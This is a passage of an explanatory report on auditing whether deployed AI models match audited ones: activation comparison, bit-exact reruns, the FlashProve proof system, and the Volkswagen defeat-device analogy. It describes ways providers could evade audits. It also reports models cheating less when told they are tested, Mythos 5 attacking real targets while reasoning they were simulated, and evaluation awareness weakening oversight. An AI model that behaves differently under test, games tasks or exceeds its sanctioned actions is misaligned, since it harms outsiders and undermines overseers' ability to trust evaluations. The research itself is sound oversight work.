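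Karvonen and colleagues also propose *Activation-DiFR*, which gets evidence from every token, including those that match. The provider and the auditor generate the same random matrix $P$, which compresses a hidden state of several thousand numbers into as few as two. The provider sends $f = Pa$, where $a$ is its hidden state. The auditor computes $\hat{f} = P\hat{a}$ from her own copy and measures the distance between them:

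$$d = \lVert f - \hat{f} \rVert_2$$

Random projections roughly preserve distances, so two hidden states that are far apart usually stay far apart after compression. The method needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. It does not need a shared sampling seed. Like TOPLOC, it can miss a substituted model, because a provider can compute valid hidden states for text that another model wrote.

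The table shows how many tokens each version needed for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models in the study. Each entry is the smallest batch tested that scored at least 0.99 at separating honest from altered set-ups (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

| Change | Tokens and seed | Compressed hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 100 | Not detected |
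| 4-bit weights | 1,000 | 4 |
| 8-bit storage of the model's working memory | 10,000 | 16 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1 | Not detected with 10,000 | Not detected |

The paper's headline figure for 4-bit weights is lower, at 300 tokens, but it was calculated without a limit on the false-alarm rate. With the 1% limit, the score at 300 tokens is 0.977.

The small temperature change went undetected because honest replies from different types of chip varied too much. When the auditor used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

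A shared seed also makes cheating harder. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit Llama model until its replies were, on average, as predictable as the original's. A test based on average predictability then did little better than guessing, but the test that used the shared seed still worked. Similar tricks could in principle work against any distribution test without a shared seed.

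Partial substitution is still hard to detect with the token version. The average reply on OpenRouter was about 600 tokens long in late 2025, so one reply is often too short to reveal 4-bit weights, and the auditor has to pool replies. If only a tenth of them come from the 4-bit copy, the average score rises a tenth as much as it would if they all did. She then needs roughly 100 times as many tokens, or 100,000. Processing them would probably cost less than a dollar, but a small difference between her hardware and the provider's could hide the rise in the score.

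### Between a behavioural check and an identity check

Rerunning a request is a test of identity, although the auditor examines outputs as she would in a test of behaviour. She is checking whether particular weights produced a particular reply. The result also depends on the rest of the system that turned the request into text, so the method can reveal some faults that a weights hash would miss. In one simulation, the sampling software chose 1% of tokens by picking at random between the two most likely, regardless of their scores. Karvonen and colleagues detected this with 10,000 tokens by counting only the most extreme mismatches.

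Unlike a hash comparison, the method passes a copy of the model in which the developer has merely reordered the units.

Rerunning requests can even expose a backdoor that no auditor could find by inventing questions. If someone planted the backdoor after the audit, a request that triggers it will get a reply that the reference copy would not have produced, so the auditor only has to rerun that request. If such requests are rare, however, her sample will probably not include one.

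### What the auditor needs

Anyone rerunning the requests needs the model's weights, which rules out most outsiders if the model is closed. A cryptographic proof could remove the need for the weights. The provider also has to let users set the seed and disclose how its software picks tokens. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested DiFR on *speculative decoding*, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. The provider would also have to log how it arrived at each token to make replies produced this way checkable.

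The auditor also needs the exact input, including the system prompt. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the change of date, rather than the hardware, caused up to 37.6% of prompts to get different replies on different chips.

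Without the provider's cooperation, an auditor can still send requests at temperature zero, where the model picks tokens without any randomness that the auditor would have to reproduce. Karvonen and colleagues did this with five services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's replies were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. The other three services' replies matched less closely. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt format, which probably accounts for much of the difference. But a dishonest provider could serve the right model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures.

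Finally, the log must contain the replies that users received. A provider could answer users with a cheap model and later fill its log with replies from the audited one. The auditor therefore has to compare the log with replies collected from users or with an independent recording of the server's network traffic.

### Progress towards exact comparison

*Hawkeye* (2026) warns that a malicious provider could hide harmful changes within any tolerance the auditor allows for rounding. If honest reruns matched bit for bit, the auditor would not need a tolerance.

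One way to achieve this is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab released routines that do so in September 2025, with a 61.5% slowdown. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used serving program. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using such routines throughout the model with "minimal performance overhead".

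These modes do not yet work for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that vLLM's deterministic mode gave identical results in every test of Llama 3.1 8B. For Gemma 3 4B, both vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes produced mismatches in every type of test, such as when the server split a long prompt into pieces. The researchers built their own serving program and proved, under stated assumptions, that its scheduling and memory management cannot change the output. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and was faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than the ordinary modes.

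A rerun on another type of chip can still differ from the original. Cooper and colleagues made the *linear layers*, which do most of a model's arithmetic, produce identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA chips, but other parts of the model may vary.

The method in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) leaves the provider's software unchanged. The provider logs everything that affects rounding: the chip type, the weights, how the model is divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. When Cankaya held these fixed, reruns matched bit for bit, except for some quantized models whose software adds numbers in whatever order the parts of the chip finish.

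The auditor may not need the same chips as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip on a 4-billion-parameter model. He estimates that checking 3,200 replies a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take at least about 30 server processors. If the provider misreported 0.1% of its replies, checking that many would give a 96% chance of catching at least one. The program does not yet handle *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Most of the leading models are of this type.

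Exact comparison is as strict as a hash, and it detects changes to the software as well as the weights. When Cankaya compared two versions of NVIDIA's software on the same type of chip, the hidden states differed by 1% to 5%. An honest provider that forgot to log such an update would fail the check.

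## FlashProve: a cryptographic proof that committed weights produced a reply

A cryptographic proof lets an auditor check a reply without holding a copy of the weights, as rerunning requests requires, or trusting a chip maker, as attestation requires. The provider does a lot of extra arithmetic to produce a file that anyone can check, and nobody knows a practical way to make a file that passes the check for a false claim. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype of such a system built by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

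FlashProve works in four steps:

1. The provider encodes the model's weights and publishes a commitment to them.
2. It answers requests as usual and keeps the text.
3. When it has to prove a reply, it repeats the calculation from the stored text on separate hardware. It records every multiplication and rounding step, and turns the record into a proof.
4. The user gives the commitment, the input, the output and the proof to a program that accepts or rejects them. She needs neither the weights nor a graphics chip.

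The result is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. FlashProve keeps the weights and all intermediate values secret, but not the model's architecture. The proof also needs *soundness*, which means that a provider has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement. FlashProve is designed for 128-bit security, at which a forger would need roughly $2^{128}$ attempts.

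### How a few checks can cover a whole calculation

One wrong number among billions could change a reply, and checking a few steps at random would almost certainly miss it. Proof systems of this kind solve the problem with polynomials. Suppose the record contains just two multiplications, 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20. The provider treats each column of numbers as the values of a polynomial at $x=0$ and $x=1$:

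$$A(x) = 2+2x \qquad B(x) = 3+2x \qquad C(x) = 6+14x$$

If both products are right, $AB - C$ is zero at $x=0$ and $x=1$, so it must be a multiple of $x(x-1)$. Here it is:

$$A(x)B(x) - C(x) = 4x^2 - 4x = x(x-1)\cdot 4$$

The provider supplies the last factor, 4, and the verifier checks the equation at a random $x$. If the provider instead claims that 4 × 5 = 21, $C(x)$ becomes $6+15x$ and the left side becomes $4x^2-5x$, which is not a multiple of $x(x-1)$. If the provider still supplies 4, the two sides agree only at $x=0$, and a check anywhere else exposes the error. Any other factor also fails at almost every point. A real record has far more numbers, so its polynomials can agree at more points, but FlashProve's number system has about $2^{64}$ points to choose from.

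The provider must not know the random point when it writes the record, so it commits to the record first and then computes the point from a hash of that commitment. Because the point comes from the hash, the provider doesn't have to exchange messages with the verifier. The checks also tie the record to the committed weights.

To keep the weights secret, the provider mixes random numbers into their encoding, so that the few encoded values each proof reveals look random. But every proof reveals more values, so the protection eventually runs out. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival system, puts the limit for one FlashProve commitment at 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

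### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

The team tested FlashProve on Maverick, the 400-billion-parameter model whose leaderboard entry caused confusion in 2025. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, and it uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. FlashProve proves the computation only for the parts that ran, and proves that those were the right parts to run. It needed one H100 graphics chip and about 290 GB of ordinary memory. The table combines figures from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*.

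| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once per commitment |
| Proving one 1,024-token request | 58 seconds |
| Proving 24 such requests together | 223 seconds, or about 9 seconds each |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove about the same number of tokens from the same model. It ran on a much weaker machine, so the times are not directly comparable. But its proof was 93.6 GB, about 5,000 times the size of FlashProve's, and took 17.7 hours to check.

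FlashProve still requires a lot of computation from the provider. Per graphics chip, a proof took about 72 times as long as vLLM needed to process the same requests, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested. 孙 notes that the comparison covers only *prefill*, the stage in which a model reads its input. Writing a reply one token at a time usually takes longer than reading the same number of tokens, so the ratio would probably be lower if the comparison included the time to write a long reply.

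### What each proof covers

The headline speed of 110 tokens per second comes from the batch of 24 requests and counts every token in each request. In the main test, each proof confirmed only the first output token after the prompt, so a cheaper model could have written everything after that token.

The team also tried an option that checks every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in proving time. The speed was 39 tokens per second, counting only the reply tokens it checked. An auditor should ask for this option, although Solberg points out that its rule is looser than that of the one-token check, which accepts only the model's highest-scoring token.

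Other restrictions rule out much of ordinary use:

- A request and its reply can have at most 1,024 tokens together, too few for a long document or conversation. A provider could also substitute a cheaper model only on longer requests, and no proof would expose it.
- FlashProve does not check random sampling, so it cannot show that a provider applied the promised temperature.
- If a provider cuts a reply short, the shorter reply still passes.
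- The proof arrives after the reply, so a user may act on a tampered answer before she learns of the tampering.

### Proving a slightly different model

A proof needs an exactly defined calculation, but rounding varies in ordinary serving software. The team therefore converted a third party's 4-bit copy of Maverick to integer arithmetic. According to Solberg, the integer model's top-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another.

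If a provider served the 16-bit model and used FlashProve's strict one-token check, about 20 to 28 of 299 honest replies would fail, assuming the rates on Wikipedia text also apply to replies. A cheaper model answering 1% of requests would add about three failures at most, which an auditor could not distinguish from chance. Checking every token strictly would cause even more false alarms. If each token independently had a 6.8% chance of a mismatch, an honest 100-token reply would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts.

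The provider can avoid the problem by serving the integer model. In that case the auditor should test the integer model too, since quantization can affect refusals. Alternatively, the check can tolerate some mismatches, as the looser rule does, but then a dishonest provider can also introduce some mismatches and still pass.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also objects that if an honest provider sometimes fails to produce a proof because the two models disagree, each failure reveals a little about the hidden calculation. Over enough requests, these leaks undermine the secrecy the proof is supposed to guarantee.

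### What Lean verifies

Claude helped build FlashProve, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the team therefore wrote the main security guarantees as formal proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof. The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, keeps the weights secret and accepts honest proofs.

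FlashProve has two verifiers, one in C++ for everyday use and a slower one in Lean. The team proved that the Lean version accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but the C++ version could still have a bug that the tests missed. An auditor who doubts an important proof can run it through the Lean verifier.

Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they express what the paper claims. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in it could leak the weights, but a correct verifier would still reject false statements, so this should worry the provider more than the auditor.

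*AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes one such mistake in a library for OpenVM, software for proving that a program ran correctly. The underlying proof system was sound, but the library accepted a value from the prover without checking it properly, so a dishonest prover could prove false equations of a certain kind.

### The cost of spot checks

A provider can prove a random sample of its replies instead of all of them. If it proves a fraction $f$ of replies and each proof takes $c$ times as much GPU time as the original calculation, total GPU time rises by a fraction $fc$. Proving one reply in 1,000 therefore adds 7.2% if each proof takes 72 times as long, and 9.4% if it takes 94 times as long.

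The number of proofs an auditor needs depends on how often the provider substitutes another model, and hardly at all on how many requests it handles. By the miss-probability formula given earlier, 299 proofs give a 95% chance of catching a 1% substitution rate. The table uses FlashProve's speed in batches of 24 and assumes that no substituted reply can pass and no honest reply fails:

| Requests answered by another model | Proofs needed | GPU time to produce them | Total download | Checking time on one thread |
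|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4.5 minutes | 0.5 GB | 10 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 46 minutes | 5.6 GB | 1.7 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7.7 hours | 56 GB | 17 hours |

It therefore makes more sense to fix the number of proofs per day or week than the share of requests proved. At one proof per thousand requests, a provider with a billion requests a day would have to make a million proofs, which would keep about 108 H100s busy around the clock. Yet 2,995 proofs, which one H100 could produce in less than a day, would be enough to detect substitution on 0.1% of requests. A provider with 10,000 requests a day would make only ten proofs a day and need a month to reach 299.

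When each proof covers only one token, the auditor needs more proofs than the table shows, because a cheaper model often picks the same next token as the audited one. If it does so 80% of the time, only a fifth of the substituted replies will fail, so she needs about five times as many proofs.

### When to draw the sample

If the provider knows in advance which requests it must prove, it can use the audited model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. The provider should therefore commit to its complete log of requests and replies before the auditor draws the sample, so that it can no longer change the replies. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also recommends random sampling from "pre-committed records". Its main plan is to examine the evidence on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as a possible alternative once they mature.

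The provider must have no control over which replies are sampled. If a hash of the log determined the sample, the provider could keep changing an unimportant detail in the log, which would change the hash, until the sample contained no substituted replies. With 299 proofs and a 1% substitution rate, about one sample in 20 contains none, so this would take only about 20 tries. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the random numbers herself after the provider has published its commitment.

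She also has to count a missing proof as a failure. Otherwise the provider could blame a technical fault whenever the sample included a substituted reply. As with reruns, she should compare the log with replies collected from users.

### Questions a valid proof leaves open

The committed weights may not be the audited ones. Because the provider mixes random numbers into the commitment, an auditor cannot recompute it even if she has the weights file. In March, she could instead ask for a proof of each reply to her test questions. Her results would then apply to the committed weights, and in June she could check that users' proofs refer to the same commitment. But a provider that made a million proofs a day would use up a commitment in about 16 days, and would then have to show that the next one contains the same weights.

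Someone may also have changed the prompt before it reached the model. FlashProve proves that an output follows from a particular input, so a proof would still be valid if that input included an unauthorised instruction, like the one someone gave Grok in May 2025. A user can detect such a change only by checking the proof against the full input she expected, which she can't do if the provider adds a secret system prompt.

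Finally, the model may be unsafe. A model with a backdoor gives valid proofs like any other, because the proof covers only the arithmetic.

A regulator using these proofs would also learn only part of what a company's chips were doing. 孙 notes that the proofs can show that the company ran the inference it reported, but cannot rule out that it also trained another model at the same time.

### Rival systems

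Solberg's system, Sable, covers more of each reply, checking every generated token, the random sampling and where the model stopped. On one graphics chip, it proved 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. Its commitment is a plain hash that anyone can recompute from the published weights, so an auditor of an open model can check directly that it matches the weights she audited.

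Sable is not zero-knowledge, however. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends Sable for open models. The proof of 4,096 tokens is about 135 MiB. Like FlashProve, Sable proves an integer version of the model, whose top choice matched the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions. The mismatches seem to affect accuracy less. On two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge exam and a set of school mathematics problems.

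FlashProve-Next takes the opposite approach and leaves the provider's serving software and number formats unchanged. Its commitment covers hidden prompts as well as the weights. After each reply, it proves only a random sample of the calculation, within a tolerance for rounding. The chance that every sample misses a bad part of the calculation follows the same formula as the chance that every query misses a substituted reply.

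At the default setting, Song guarantees detection only if at least half of the calculation is bad, so a provider could skip just under half and still pass. Answering with a smaller model would make nearly all of it bad. The default takes 105 samples from each of three groups. It needs that many because a hash chooses the samples, so the provider can keep trying until they miss the bad parts, and Song allows for $2^{64}$ tries. If the provider had only one try, ten samples would miss a half-bad calculation less than once in 1,000 times. Guaranteeing detection when only a tenth of the calculation is bad requires 2,073 samples in total, about 6.6 times as many as the default.

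The measurements come from models much smaller than Maverick. A proof with fewer samples took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Song also says the formal argument that this version keeps the weights secret is unfinished.

*NANOZK* instead produces a separate fixed-size proof for each layer of the model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds its checks on methods for computing with hidden data. The checks add little overhead, but the privacy methods add a lot, so the approach mainly suits users who already need the privacy.

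The startup Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs of inference practical. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that its system handles up to 16,000 tokens and uses integers for matrix multiplication. The company describes both as temporary limits, and its published speeds as early results from a single H100.

Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that no lab had announced plans to deploy FlashProve when Anthropic released it. Anthropic called the work "intermediate progress".

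## Certified engine software and the Volkswagen case

Car emissions regulators already use both kinds of check. Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify it, partly through a behavioural check, a laboratory test that measures exhaust emissions. For cars already in use, California adds an identity check, in which an inspection station reads the name and checksum of the engine software and compares them with approved versions.

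### Reading the software's name and checksum

A car's engine computer can report two identifiers for its program. The *calibration identification* (Cal ID) is the name the manufacturer gave the program, and the *calibration verification number* (CVN) is a code calculated from the program itself. *California Smog Inspectors to Check for Illegally Tuned Vehicles*, a SEMA News article from a trade association for car accessory companies, compares the Cal ID to a file name and the CVN to a checksum. *Cal ID and CVN Detect Programming Modifications*, from the Bureau of Automotive Repair, which runs California's Smog Check emissions inspection, explains that modifying the program changes the CVN.

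California has had the legal power to fail cars for modified software since 2013 and began doing so on 19 July 2021, a year later than planned. According to *BAR-OIS Modified Software Implementation* (Hedglin, 2021), the inspection system compares each car's data with data from similar vehicles. A car passes if it has the manufacturer's software or a modified version approved by the California Air Resources Board. Otherwise, the owner must have approved software reinstalled and bring the car back. An owner who disputes the result can go to a referee, who asks for a dealer's signed statement that the calibration ID and calibration verification number are correct for that car.

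Autoblog (2021) points out that the inspector does not have to show that the modified software increases emissions. Like a weights hash, the CVN flags harmless changes along with harmful ones. The list of approved versions reduces this problem, and an AI auditor could keep a similar list of hashes for the converted copies she has tested.

The Bureau expected 5 to 10 cars a day to fail for modified software. California inspects about a million vehicles a month, and about 10,000 of them fail for other reasons, according to trade association figures quoted in Ford Muscle's *According to BAR you can still tune a vehicle in California*. The forecast is therefore about one failure in every 3,300 to 6,700 inspections. The true share of modified cars could be higher, because owners know when their inspection is due and can reinstall the approved software beforehand. An AI provider could likewise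 restore the audited model before a check if the auditor hashed its files only on pre-announced dates.

A CVN is also weaker evidence than attestation, because the car's own computer reports the number and no separate hardware signs it. Someone who rewrites the software could try to make the new version report the old number.

### Software that recognised the test

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the US market. Supervisors realised that the engine could not both meet a strict new limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants, and attract enough buyers. Volkswagen admitted this in the statement of facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. The engineers solved the problem with software that recognised the official test.

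Regulators tested each car on rollers, where the wheels turn but nobody steers, and used fixed, published driving patterns. EPA's notice to Volkswagen, quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*, lists the signals the software used to detect a test, including the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If the signals matched a test, the car ran its emission controls fully and met the limit. In normal driving it ran them much less and emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

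In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was keeping the cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only when it detected a test, and they used the steering wheel angle to make detection more reliable. Volkswagen put this version in new cars and later added it to older ones during maintenance. It told regulators that the 2014 update was meant to improve the cars.

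### Why an identity check would have passed

The certified software itself almost certainly contained the function, judging by the official documents. According to the statement of facts, a supervisor let the project go ahead in 2007 knowing that the cars could pass the US tests only with this software, and Volkswagen installed it from the first model year, 2009. Its employees described the emission controls to regulators in detail but omitted the function. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen later disclosed a second calibration, intended to run only during certification tests, in all three generations of the engine.

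If EPA had recorded the CVN when it certified the 2012 Jetta, and an inspector had later read the CVN of a customer's 2012 Jetta, the numbers would have correctly matched, because the customer's car had the certified software. When an identity check passes, the audit's findings apply to the deployed system, but that system also has any defects the audit missed.

The 2014 update would have changed the CVN, but California's current rule would have allowed the change because it came from the manufacturer. A stricter rule requiring a new test after every change would not have helped either, because the updated cars would have detected the laboratory test even more reliably.

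A checksum is more useful once someone has found the problem, because bad results, like good ones, apply to every car with the same software. If investigators find the function in one version, they can conclude that every car with that version has it, without driving each one. Volkswagen and its subsidiaries had sold about 585,000 cars with such software in the United States.

### Measurements on the road

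West Virginia University conducted the study that exposed the cars, at the request of the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five routes in California that included motorways, city streets and mountain roads. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, and two of the cars went through the standard test at CARB's laboratory. The report kept the cars anonymous, but West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *WVU researchers help bust Volkswagen for pollution violations* named them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

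| Car | NOx on the five routes | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 5 to 20 times the limit | About 40% of the limit |
| BMW | At or below the limit, except on mountain roads (about 10 times) | Not tested |

The road tests began with warm engines, so the extra pollution from cold engines cannot explain the gap. The researchers had also checked all three cars for fault codes and found none.

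Even so, the measurements did not show why the Volkswagens polluted more on the road. The BMW had also exceeded the limit on mountain roads, and earlier European tests had found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the limit on average, so a high reading did not prove cheating. Results also depended on the route. On the long trip, the Volkswagen with urea injection averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed, so it would have passed a road test confined to those stretches.

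Regulators already tested cars taken from ordinary use, but they tested them on rollers in a laboratory, and US rules did not require road tests for passenger cars. An auditor makes the same mistake if she sends standard test questions to the public endpoint and assumes the answers show how the model behaves with users.

The researchers ran their tests between March and May 2013, according to a timeline from their research centre, CAFEE (2019), and submitted the report on 15 May 2014. Establishing the cause took almost 16 more months. Volkswagen gave CARB false explanations and offered technical fixes, while CARB ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. US regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee, against supervisors' instructions, told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on the rollers. Volkswagen admitted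 on 3 September that it had installed a *defeat device*, the legal term for such software, and EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September. The regulators' power to withhold certificates probably did much to secure an explanation for the discrepancy that the road tests had revealed.

### AI models that suspect a test

An AI model may also behave differently in a test, even if nobody designed it to. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend). Anthropic says that the model's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2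 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The 96% figure measures suspicion of being tested, which may not change how a model behaves. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to behaviour. It used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for transcripts in which the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's results of 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

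A small experiment suggests that a model's behaviour can change greatly when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the related model Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it did so in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The weights were the same with and without the line, so an auditor could not have used a hash to determine which rate to expect in use. peralice calls these results very tentative. They come from a couple of days' work on an artificial task, and Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task whose grading had exploitable flaws.

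Suspicion can also accompany worse behaviour. In July 2026, UK AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. But it also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

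XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the test. Repeating the same test cannot settle the question if the newer models recognise it.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote a separate mode for tests, so investigators could look for the code, read the emails and question the staff. There is no sign that anyone wrote a test mode for Claude, and Anthropic's published principles ask it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model that is good at working out its situation from context will probably also be good at recognising tests, so a developer cannot simply delete this ability as Volkswagen could delete a function. Volkswagen's software always made the car cleaner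 in a test, but a model's suspicion that it is being tested may improve its behaviour, worsen it or make no difference.

Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently once deployed, which would be closer to the Volkswagen case. It expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test. The model itself would then be concealing the difference, and the developer might know no more about it than the auditor.

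### Testing in ordinary use

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests and sees no bad behaviour, but finds signs in 960 of them that the model suspected it was being tested. If suspicion affects behaviour, she can use only the other 40 to judge how the model acts when it suspects nothing. By the $3/r$ rule, 40 clean results show only that the rate of bad behaviour is below about 7%, while 1,000 would show that it is below 0.3%. She would need 25,000 tests of the same kind to get back to 0.3%. Even this assumes that the 40 resemble ordinary requests and that her tools detect every suspicion.

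She can also measure the effect of suspicion directly, as peralice did, by running the same task with and without a clue that it is a test. A small difference is reassuring only if the version without the clue seems real to the model, because if it suspects a test in both versions, the comparison will show no difference even when suspicion strongly affects its behaviour.

The closest equivalent to driving a car on the road is for an auditor to judge the model's replies in a random sample of past conversations with real users. A provider that recognises audit queries could not have singled these conversations out, because they had not yet been chosen for the audit when the model replied. But privacy rules limit what the auditor can read, and a random sample will contain few of the dangerous requests she most wants to know about. If she replays a long task that used websites and files, she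 has to simulate them, and flaws in the simulation may reveal that it is a test.

Tests in real conditions are also riskier for AI agents than for cars. A badly designed diesel emits some extra pollution during a test drive, while an agent with internet access can attack strangers, as Mythos 5 did. UK AISI's cyber tests included live internet access as standard at the time, but no longer do. The change protects outsiders but makes the tests less like ordinary use.

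Monitoring can cover some of what tests miss. Developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning while it works, so that they can stop it before it does harm. The review happens during real tasks, with real websites and files. But UK AISI reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

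## What the law counts as the same model

California's car inspectors compare engine software with a list of approved versions, so they don't have to judge whether a change matters. The main AI laws have no such list. They require a new assessment or report once a model or system has changed enough, but they differ on how much change is enough and who decides.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for *high-risk systems*, such as software that ranks job applicants, and another for general-purpose models, such as the language model inside that software. Before a company puts a high-risk system on the market, it must carry out a *conformity assessment* to check whether the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the company does this without an outside auditor. It then signs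 a declaration of conformity.

Annex V of the EU AI Act requires the EU declaration of conformity to give the system's name, its type and "any additional unambiguous reference allowing the identification and traceability" of the system. A hash of the weights and the system prompt would fit that description. A version number might also fit, although a provider could change the model and keep the same number.

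Under the Act, the effects of a change, not the reference, determine whether the old assessment lapses. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3(23) defines as a later change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applications, and later rewrites the tool's system prompt. If the new prompt also tells the model to rate current employees for promotion, the purpose has changed and the company must assess the tool again. If the prompt only makes the tool's summaries shorter, the old assessment still applies. Cases between these two are harder, such as a prompt that makes the rankings slightly less accurate. The company has to notice the drop in accuracy before it can decide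 whether the tool still complies.

The exemption for planned changes works a little like the set of acceptable configurations in API-TAIL. A company that expects to compress its model can test the compressed copy as part of the first assessment and switch to it later without another assessment. Article 43(4) has a similar exemption for systems that keep learning in use, if the company settled and documented the changes in advance. Both exemptions are reasonable when the company has tested the changes it listed. The risk is that a company lists many changes and tests few of them.

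None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They are due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Developers of general-purpose models can comply with their part of the Act by following the European Commission's voluntary code of practice. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models, and the chapter's chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the underlying obligations. A developer that follows the chapter assesses each model's *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and sends the results to the EU's AI Office in a Model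 Report.

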